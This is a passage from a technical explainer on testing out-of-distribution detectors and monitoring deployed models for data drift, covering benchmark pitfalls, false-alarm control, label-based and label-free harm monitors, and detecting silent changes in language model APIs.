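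For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues chose the adjacent sets by content. CIFAR-100 contains objects much like those in CIFAR-10, for instance, while the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. This was difficult for ImageNet because its classes are so varied, so they labelled the sets on which detectors did worse as adjacent and the others as far. Part of the gap between adjacent and far scores on ImageNet therefore results from how the sets were labelled.

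The table gives AUROCs on the ImageNet-1K suite from papers published in 2026. The first two rows come from Park and colleagues, the third from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, and the fourth from *Don't Replace, Complement*, which proposes PLUS, a signal that a team can add to an existing score. The papers use different classifiers, so differences between rows are not due to the scores alone.

| Score | SSB-hard (adjacent) | NINCO (adjacent) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
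|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| FOLD with capped features | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| GEN | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| GEN with PLUS | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Progress on the adjacent sets has been slow. The best average over SSB-hard and NINCO was 0.82 in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 comparison, and GEN with PLUS reaches 0.85. Changing the network can help more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.78 with the older ResNet-50 and 0.93 with EVA02-L, a large modern network. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the much larger DINOv3-7B reached only 0.86.

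These figures may overstate how well the large networks recognise unfamiliar inputs. Developers often pretrain such networks on ImageNet-21K, which contains SSB-hard's categories, so those categories may not be new to them. The 0.93 is also the best score among many detectors, picked after the results were known, and a team choosing a detector in advance could easily choose a worse one.

Miss rates are comparable between papers only if the papers define FPR95 the same way. The usual definition, given in the previous section, fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass. OpenOOD instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and measures the share of familiar inputs that are flagged. Park and colleagues list an FPR95 of 74% for MSP on SSB-hard. Under OpenOOD's definition, this means that catching 95% of the SSB-hard images would also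 flag about three-quarters of the familiar ones.

A test still needs a few inputs far from the training domain, because some detectors fail on these even when they do better on adjacent ones. With the classifier in *Don't Replace, Complement*, the energy score's AUROC averaged 0.65 on the adjacent sets and 0.53 on the far ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Checking that the test inputs are really new

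A mistake in choosing the test inputs can make a good detector look broken. *Decodable but Not Detectable* corrected a scanned-document benchmark that had used memos as the unfamiliar class. The model had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data also included them, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar.

Retraining the model without memos raised the detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The AUROC of two standard scores on the same documents also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance. But even before retraining, a simple classifier with access to the labels could separate the memos from the other documents perfectly.

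The paper uses this pattern to check for leaks. The check raises a warning if a classifier trained with labels separates the unfamiliar class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) while the better of the two standard scores stays below 0.65. A class that is truly new but hard to detect is usually harder for the trained classifier to separate too. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false warning in 32 clean tests.

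A more reliable way to test a suspect class is to remove it from the detector's familiar data and score it again without changing the model. In the deliberate leaks, the better standard score had an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and 0.81 to 1.00 with it removed.

An audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, 18 far and six adjacent, raised only one warning. It was for an adjacent pair, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that this pair is just difficult, because CIFAR-100's narrow categories cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad ones contain. This type of leak seems to be rare in the standard image benchmarks, although the audit did not include the ImageNet suites.

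Those suites have a different problem, which the check was not designed to find. A picture from a new category can also show a familiar object, such as a dog beside an unfamiliar piece of furniture. NINCO's creators took 400 images from each of several popular test sets and removed any that contained an ImageNet-1K object, which left only 208 of the SSB-hard images. On this cleaned sample, the best AUROC in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* rose from 0.93 to 0.94. For SSB-easy, a companion set meant to be less difficult, it rose from 0.92 to 0.99, so the expected difference in difficulty appeared only after cleaning.

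*Fi-ImageNet-1k* proposes a test set with 655 unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation data. Because they come from the same collection as the familiar images, a detector gets little help from differences in how people gathered the images. The best AUROC on this set was 0.84.

A test set may also contain exact copies of training pictures. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a photograph that appears in both ImageNet and Places, a collection of scenes used as unfamiliar inputs in an older benchmark. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with CIFAR and 1,305 from Places365 before using those sets. A team building its own test can search for near-copies with software, but people still have to check the pictures for familiar objects.

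### Generating tests from changes already seen

Collecting and labelling new test inputs takes time. With tabular data, a team can instead alter labelled reference cases to match a change it has noticed in live data. The team already knows the right answers for these cases, so it can measure the system's error at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* develops this idea and shows that the team must first know what caused the change.

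Suppose a music service predicts which customers will cancel. In the reference data, 800 of 1,000 customers are active and 200 are inactive. The model's error rate is 10% for active customers and 30% for inactive ones, or 14% overall. Later, half the customers appear inactive. If 300 more customers really have stopped listening, the service can estimate the new error rate by giving inactive customers more weight. Half of 10% plus half of 30% is 20%.

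But a failed table join might have replaced the activity of 300 active customers with zeros. The model would then treat these loyal customers as likely to leave. If it is wrong about 60% of them, it makes 180 mistakes. With 50 more on the other 500 active customers and 60 on the truly inactive ones, it makes 290 mistakes across 1,000 customers, an error rate of 29%. The activity records look the same in both situations.

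The researchers found the same effect with a real cancellation model and simulated changes. They estimated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth on average:

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight the cases | Keep the labels, change the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
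| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was correct. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

The paper's method reproduces the two kinds of change separately. The data pipeline records details such as whether a join succeeded, how old a stored value is and which version of the software produced it. The team uses these records to introduce the same faults into the reference data at the same rate. It then reweights the cases to match the new population, using only variables that the faults did not affect. On twelve public datasets with missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.026, compared with 0.048 for assuming no change and 0.038 for reweighting alone. For a model of loan defaults,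 however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1 when values were missing.

These tests can also show which faults are worth repairing. In a twelve-week simulation, a failed join affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 12, updating out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score.

The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled. The researchers could not establish the cause. They simulated all the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that the team had identified each one correctly. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified.

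The paper measures the system's errors, not a detector's response, but a team could run the same altered records through its detector and count how many it flags. The records are good examples of inputs just outside the training domain, because a customer record with a misplaced zero looks like many genuine ones.

### What a pass leaves untested

A pass applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input that the team tested. The traffic authority's detector may do well on tractors, fog and a second model of camera, but still accept horse-drawn carts as vans or fail after a software update changes the cameras' colours. Testing it on more tractors would give a more precise estimate of its performance on tractors, but wouldn't show how it handles carts or changed colours.

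Good results on a public benchmark are weak evidence that a detector will work well in another field. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found that the best detector depended on the kind of familiar data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. In one set of trials, which included holding out whole clusters of materials, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance had average AUROCs within about 0.05 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. According to the paper, detectors often exceed 0.85 on image benchmarks.

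A pass also applies only to the version the team tested. Ryan and McDermid point out that developers retrain models often and each update can change the conditions in which the model actually works. They suggest using monitoring to keep looking for gaps after deployment. For example, if a driver's complaint reveals that the classifier labelled a horse-drawn cart as a van, the authority can add carts to its next test.

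## Deciding when a change should raise an alarm

A monitor for a deployed system runs every day, or even on every input, and someone has to decide which results should raise an alarm. Repeated tests produce false alarms even when nothing has changed, and many real changes do no harm. Alarms in either case waste people's time, and people may stop responding to them.

### How false alarms add up

If a team runs a batch test once a day with a threshold of 0.05 and the data never drift, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, if the tests are independent.

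*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable. A stricter threshold only delays the first one.

Many teams repeat a test on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives, rather than waiting for a fresh batch. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on the grades that a language model gave to a fixed set of answers. A test at the 0.05 level raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another. When Li introduced a change, the test had already raised an alarm on 16 of 60 streams in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second. False alarms accumulate more slowly than with independent tests because consecutive windows share most of their data, but they still accumulate.

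In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with the Adult Income dataset, a standard collection of census records with 14 input variables. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

| Cases per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
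| PSI above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| KS tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on only 1.6 days with 200, because its fixed limit of 0.2 is not adjusted for sample size. Chance variation alone can explain the alarms at 50 cases a day. By the chi-squared approximation, if the reference sample is large and a variable has ten equally full bins, its PSI exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time, so at least one of 14 such variables almost always exceeds the limit. With 100 cases a day, the same calculation predicts alarms on about seven days, but PSI raised them on 29. Rare values in some of the variables probably account for the difference, since nearly empty bins inflate PSI.

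Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the other tests' false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without the correction, at every batch size, for KS, MMD and a third test. The paper also gives the corrected threshold for 14 variables as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. MMD tests all the variables jointly once a day, so at the 0.05 level it should have raised about 75 false alarms in the 1,500 days that Singh simulated across all batch sizes. The tables imply nine, close to the ten or so that a threshold of 0.007 would produce. Singh may therefore have used the stricter threshold for both sets of results, and the simulation does not show what the correction achieves.

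A test that raises few false alarms is not useful if it misses real drift. When Singh shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years, the KS tests flagged up to 90% of the days with drift and the domain classifier up to 46%, but MMD flagged almost none.

### What a Bonferroni correction costs

A team can apply the Bonferroni correction across days as well as across variables. For 30 daily tests, the team divides 0.05 by 30 and raises an alarm only if a p-value falls below the result, about 0.0017. The chance of any false alarm in the 30 days is then at most 5%.

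The correction slows detection. If a single test at the 0.05 level would detect a lasting change 80% of the time, each day's corrected test detects it only about 37% of the time, and the average wait rises from 1.25 days to 2.7. The delay is much longer for smaller changes. If a change moves the daily average by one standard error, the average wait rises from about six days to about two months, which is longer than the 30 days the correction covers.

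A monitor with no end date can't divide its threshold by the number of tests. It can instead allow itself less and less each day, so that the daily thresholds never add up to more than 0.05. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe one such schedule, in which the threshold on day i is

0.05 × 6 / (π² × i²)

This gives 0.030 on the first day and 0.000034 on the thirtieth. The correction is also stricter than necessary when successive tests reuse earlier data, because it ignores the overlap between them. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that confidence bounds corrected this way were considerably looser than bounds designed for continuous monitoring, so a monitor using them would miss more real changes.

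### Cumulative sums and adaptive windows

Daily tests on separate batches discard yesterday's evidence. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) keeps it. Let xₜ be the figure for day t, such as the error rate or the average OOD score, and let μ₀ be its normal value. The chart starts at zero and follows

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance k stops small fluctuations from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. One slightly bad day adds little, but a run of them pushes S over the limit.

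If the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4, both in standard deviations, raises a false alarm about once in 340 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about eight days on average. Testing each day separately, with a threshold that gives the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 days. For a jump of three standard deviations, the separate test is slightly faster, taking 1.7 days instead of about 2, because one day's data are then usually enough.

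Raising h to 5 reduces false alarms to about one every 930 days, but detecting the smaller rise then takes ten days instead of eight. Every method in this field involves the same trade-off. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal as controlling false alarms while minimising detection delay, and traces it to work that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

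The Page-Hinkley test is a similar method. It reads a stream one example at a time and flags the first point where the cumulative deviation from the baseline exceeds a threshold (*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, 2026). For both methods, a team has to choose a threshold that suits its own data. For example, the figures above would be wrong for a hospital whose admissions rise every Monday, because its daily admissions are not independent.

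An adaptive window addresses a different choice, which is how much recent data to use. A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, and a long one is steady but slow. The best-known method, ADWIN, lets the window grow while the data are stable. At each step it tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. For values between 0 and 1, the required difference is

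√( ln(4n/δ) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the false alarm rate that the team accepts at each step. With δ = 0.05 and 500 cases in each part, an error rate has to change by 15 percentage points. With 5,000 in each, about 5 points is enough. The guarantee applies to one step at a time, so false alarms can still accumulate over a long deployment.

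### Tests that stay valid however often a team looks

An anytime-valid test limits the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm, no matter how often the team checks the results or when it stops. Such tests usually work like a series of bets.

Suppose a model's error rate has been 8%, and the team learns the correct answer for each new case. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on every case that the model will be wrong. An error multiplies the money by 1.92, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.92. If the error rate is still 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a fair game starting with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The team can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising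 a false alarm.

If the error rate rises to 16%, the money grows by about 3.5% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 87 cases. If the error rate rises to 12%, the money takes about 610 cases to reach 20.

This test is slower to detect a rise in the error rate after a long period without one. While the error rate is 8%, the money typically shrinks, and after 100 cases about 0.09 units are left. A rise to 16% then takes about 160 cases to detect instead of 87. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests reaches the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this changes the guarantee. With a limit of 20, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 cases. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases, the limit has to be 10,000, and a rise to 16% then takes about 270 cases to detect.

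Li compared an anytime-valid test with a Page-Hinkley test whose threshold was set using 60 drift-free streams. Both kept false alarms below the intended 10%. When the grading model was replaced by a slightly more lenient version, the anytime-valid test detected the change in 97% of streams in one dataset and 83% in the other, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page-Hinkley test. The anytime-valid test also detected a large artificial change sooner, in 120 and 140 steps, while the Page-Hinkley test took 295 and 165. Li designed the anytime-valid test, and the result may not hold for other kinds of data. On a standard benchmark, Farran's anytime-valid monitor detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer to detect drift that affected only part of the input range.

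### Changes that do no harm

Even a perfectly controlled drift test may detect changes that don't matter to the team. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in operation.

Solozobov's own experiment had a similar problem. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans issued in 2008 on the Lending Club platform, then used it to score loans from each of the next ten years. Four monitors tracked input PSI, score PSI and two measures of the model's confidence. By 2012 all four were over their limits, and they stayed there through 2018, so their alarms could not have signalled a new problem during those seven years.

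Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the useful distinction is between harmful and harmless changes, not between covariate shift and label shift. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Only moving the digits within the picture consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 points they allowed, although this is probably the least disruptive alteration to a person. Motion blur and added zigzag lines did less damage. In a second experiment, a model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the densest of three levels of fog consistently made these sets miss the correct label too often.

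They also tried a monitor that tests whether the data still behave like a single unchanging stream. It reliably detected only sudden drifts, and it responded similarly to harmless and harmful slow drifts. It did not detect a harmful shift that was already present on the first day, because the data did not change after that.

Whether a change is harmful depends on how the model is used. A bank may expect defaults to rise in a recession and want to know only whether its model still separates riskier loans from safer ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor that takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether they occur among the loans the model rated as risky.

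### Monitoring the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that raises an alarm only for a harmful shift, meaning one that raises the error rate by more than a tolerance fixed in advance:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled calibration cases from before deployment, and calculate an upper bound U that the true original error rate is unlikely to exceed.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in error that the team can accept.
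3. As labels arrive for new cases, update a lower bound L on the running error, which is the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

Suppose the model gets 8% of 2,000 calibration cases wrong, and the team accepts a 2.5% chance that the upper bound is too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any error measure between 0 and 1, adds this margin:

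√( ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000) ) = 0.030

The upper bound is therefore about 11%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm line is about 16%.

The lower bound must cross this line to raise an alarm, so the observed error rate must be higher still. After 1,000 new cases, even a bound valid for only one check lies 4.3 points below the observed rate, so the model would have to be wrong more than 20% of the time. A bound that stays valid at every check lies further below. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors, which is small when errors are rare. In this example, a bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes puts the original error rate at no more than 9.3%, which lowers the alarm line to about 14%.

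If the lower bound also has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires a bounded error measure and independent cases but makes no assumption about the kind of drift. It also covers concept drift, because the monitor uses correct answers.

The running error can be slow to reflect a late change. Suppose the model's error rate is 8% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. The running error doesn't pass 13%, the original rate plus the tolerance, until more than 7,000 further cases have arrived, and the alarm comes later still. If the error rate rises only to 12%, the running error never passes 13%. A team that wants faster alarms can restart the monitor at intervals or use a method designed to detect changes at an unknown time. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes one with a shorter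 expected delay for larger, more harmful rises in the error rate.

The labels must also represent the cases the team cares about. A lender's running error, for example, leaves out the applicants it rejected.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

If experts have to provide the labels, a team may be able to afford only a few a day. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add predicted labels from a second model, which can be larger than the deployed one or even the deployed model itself. Their estimate of the current error rate is

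error against predicted labels, on unlabelled cases + (error against true labels − error against predicted labels), on labelled cases

The expression in brackets corrects for the second model's mistakes. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the predicted labels on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with true labels, it disagrees with the predicted labels on 11% but is wrong on 15%. The predicted labels understate the error by 4 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% + 4% = 16%.

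The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same stream. Any bias in the predicted labels appears in both terms and cancels. The false alarm guarantee is therefore the same as when the monitor used only true labels, and so is the alarm rule.

A good second model makes the estimate less noisy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues give a formula for the estimate's variance. If there is one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones, both measures of error average 16%, and their correlation is 0.8, the variance is a little less than half of what it would be with the true label alone. If the correlation is zero, the variance is roughly twice the true-label variance. The method therefore multiplies both terms that use predicted labels by a weight, η, which is set from earlier data. If the second model is uninformative, the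 weight shrinks and the monitor relies mainly on true labels. A larger weight also widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bounds.

The researchers tested this with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step and accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| | Error passes the permitted level | Alarm with predicted labels added | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
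| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

Predicted labels cut the delay from 200 steps to 160 for the photographs and from 250 to 220 for the questions. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm for the photographs in the period tested. Better second models led to earlier alarms. For the question-answering system, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five second models and at step 450 with the strongest.

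These gains of 12% to 20% are useful but modest, and the monitor still needed 160 or more true labels after the harm began. At a stricter false alarm limit, such as 5%, both versions would take longer.

### Estimating errors without labels

When no labels arrive, a team can train a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) build a monitor on this idea in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. The second model only needs to separate inputs with large errors from the rest, not predict the size of each error accurately.

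They first choose what counts as a large error, then set a threshold on the predicted error so that few inputs above it are flagged by mistake. In production, they track the share of inputs above the threshold and use the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Suppose 11% of calibration cases have large errors. The second model correctly flags 8% of all calibration cases and falsely flags another 2%. Later, it flags 18% of all cases. If false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 16% now have large errors. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the alarm threshold is 14%, so the team should raise an alarm, ignoring the margins for sampling error.

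The guarantee from Amoukou and colleagues holds only if, on average over the time since deployment, the share of inputs with a high predicted error but a low true error never rises above its original level. A new scanner could break this assumption by making easy images look like difficult ones. The share of flagged images would then rise and the monitor would raise an alarm, even though the model was still performing well.

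To test the method, the researchers removed most examples of certain groups from four tabular datasets, including ones on house prices and bicycle hire, before training. They then gradually reintroduced those groups. The second models predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation, but they identified between 40% and 90% of the inputs with large errors. The share of flags that were wrong was almost always below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%. The researchers' assumption was often violated, but only slightly.

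These tests favoured the method, because a model predictably does worse on groups missing from its training data. The assumption also protects only against false alarms. Like any other monitor that doesn't use labels, the method misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Other label-free methods need different assumptions. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes pure label shift. A flu season may fit that assumption, but a new variant with different symptoms would violate it.

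### When only labels reveal the change

Solozobov tested the limit of label-free monitoring by reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the Lending Club loans and leaving the applications untouched. None of the monitors' readings changed, which was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the outcomes.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated such a change in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, using a survey of mental health among technology workers and a model that predicts who has sought treatment. The model relied heavily on whether people said their mental health interfered with their work. The researchers fitted a simulator to the survey and gradually halved the strength of the link between this answer and seeking treatment, as if more people had begun to treat themselves. The distribution of survey answers stayed the same throughout.

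The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 over 20 steps. KS tests on the three most influential inputs never gave a significant result, and neither did a test based on principal component analysis. A third monitor, which took the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the 22 inputs, raised alarms on 14 of the 21 measurements, starting when the link had weakened by only 5%. Since the distribution of the inputs never changed, these were all false alarms and not a reliable signal.

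The researchers also simulated a monitor that used labels and raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5 percentage points. Each step lasted about 1.7 days.

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | None in 20 steps |
| One year | None in 20 steps |

With a delay of one month, the first alarm would have come around day 40. By then, at 300 predictions a day, the system would have made about 9,000 predictions after its performance fell. The alarm at step 6 was also partly luck. With 500 cases per step, precision varies by about 2.5 points through sampling alone, and the monitor with immediate labels raised no alarm at the next three steps.

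Such delays are common. According to Solozobov, labels take 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Lafrance and colleagues therefore recommend simulating possible changes before deployment. In their example, precision fell below 0.70 when the link between work interference and the outcome was weakened by about a third, but not when the links for four other influential inputs were halved. A team with these results would know to check the work interference link first, if its simulator resembled the real world.

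### Matching the method to the labels

If labels arrive promptly, the team should monitor the error rate directly with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, because it covers every kind of drift and does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. A CUSUM chart on the same errors can detect a change sooner, but its false alarm rate depends on how well the team has calibrated it. Batch tests on the inputs are then mainly useful for finding the cause.

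The same monitor still works when labels are delayed, but its alarms are delayed at least as long as the labels. Batch tests can help in the meantime if the team responds to a flag by getting some labels early, for instance by asking investigators to review a sample of recent transactions.

When cost limits the number of labels, the team should choose the cases to label at random and add labels predicted by the second model. It can check on past data whether the predicted labels agree with the true ones closely enough to help. In the betting example with a limit of 10,000, labelling ten random cases a day would be enough to reveal a rise in the error rate from 8% to 16% in about four weeks.

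If there are no labels, error estimation is the best available method because it at least tries to measure harm. The team should write down the assumption the estimate relies on and the changes that would make it false. If the system's mistakes are serious, it may be better to spend the money on a few labels, which can also reveal concept drift.

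## Drift in language models and agents

The methods described so far compare incoming data with a sample of the training data, or rely on correct answers that arrive later. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on a commercial language model has no such sample, because the developer did not publish the training text. Nobody outside the developer can therefore check directly whether a prompt lies outside the training distribution. The provider can also replace the model without notice, so the company may not control which version it uses.

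### Substitutes for the training data

The company can store prompts from a period when the assistant worked well and use them as reference data to compare with later prompts. This reveals whether customers have started asking for something new to the company, but the model may have already learned to handle such requests in its general training.

Testers can also use material dated after the model's training data end. Training data that end in June contain no reports of an event that happened in September. However, most of a September news report resembles earlier reports, so a late date doesn't make the material difficult.

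Another substitute is a set of questions the model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has been prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for the dog and asks what dose to give, without stating the dog's weight. The question contains nothing unfamiliar, but nobody could answer it without the weight. These tests measure whether a model declines when it should, which overlaps only partly with recognising unfamiliar inputs.

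### Changes in the users' prompts

Teams can run the batch tests described earlier on prompt embeddings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes sorting prompts into clusters and monitoring each cluster's share of traffic and estimated answer quality. It also proposes monitoring the share of prompts that fit no cluster, which should rise when a new topic appears. The paper does not test alarms based on these measures on real traffic, so their false alarm rates are unknown.

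Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They made 192 pairs of settings, each with an old setting and a new one that differed in time, user group or region. For each pair, they trained one small language model on data from the old setting and another on data that included the new one. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answers to 100 prompts from the new setting.

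The shift was measured with MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of two sets of texts. The score is close to 1 when the sets match and close to 0 when they differ greatly.

| What differed | MAUVE | Old-setting model lost | Old-setting model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

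The user groups had the smallest measured shift, but their loss rate was almost as high as that of the regions, so the distance between embeddings is a poor predictor of harm. Some of the contrast is due to the study's design. In the time comparisons, the second model also trained on the earlier months, so the two models shared much of their data. Within those comparisons, the shift and the losses both grew as the time gap widened.

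Perplexity, one of the more obvious scores for detecting unfamiliar prompts, hardly distinguished the shifted prompts from random samples. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and Seegmiller and Preum suspect that a model pretrained on so much text predicts few prompts badly.

The loss rates measure how much a model would gain from training on the right users, but not how many of its answers were wrong. Heavy users often reused templates, so some of the second models may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a large general-purpose model might lose less.

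### Has the model changed, or have its users?

Teams can also monitor outputs, such as answer length or the share of refusals. If answers to live prompts get longer, customers may be asking harder questions, or the provider may have changed the model. Teams can separate these causes by sending the same test prompts at regular intervals, with the same settings and instructions, because customers cannot affect the answers to those prompts.

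| Live prompts | Answers to fixed prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Users are asking for different things |
| Unchanged | Changed | The provider changed the model or the systems that run it |
| Changed | Changed | Both |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but complaints rise | The correct answers changed, for example after a new refund policy |

*You've Changed* (2025) applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to linguistic features of a model's answers to a set of prompts. The test could distinguish between language models and detect changes caused by instructions that an attacker had inserted into the prompt.

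*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. They recorded the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These numbers vary between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In laboratory trials on deliberately altered models, the method had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.88 for asking 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $332.

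They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider, hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 were real. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned them.

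*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. At temperature 0, a model should always return its most likely token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, so that only one of them appears. The researchers found these prompts by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced different answers.

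They sampled each of five tied prompts 50 times as a reference, then three times a day. With two equally likely tokens, three samples will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. To avoid mistaking this for a change, they averaged over the five prompts and counted only differences that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had been going to a different model with 14 billion.

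Neither method can distinguish a new model from the old one running on new hardware or software, and neither shows whether the change does any harm. A company that gets an alarm still needs a second fixed set, made up of its own tasks with known good answers, to check whether quality has fallen.

Fixed prompts can also miss a change that affects only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure faults in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, a daily test that sends one request will miss it on most days, while a test that sends 20 has a 97% chance of receiving at least one affected answer.

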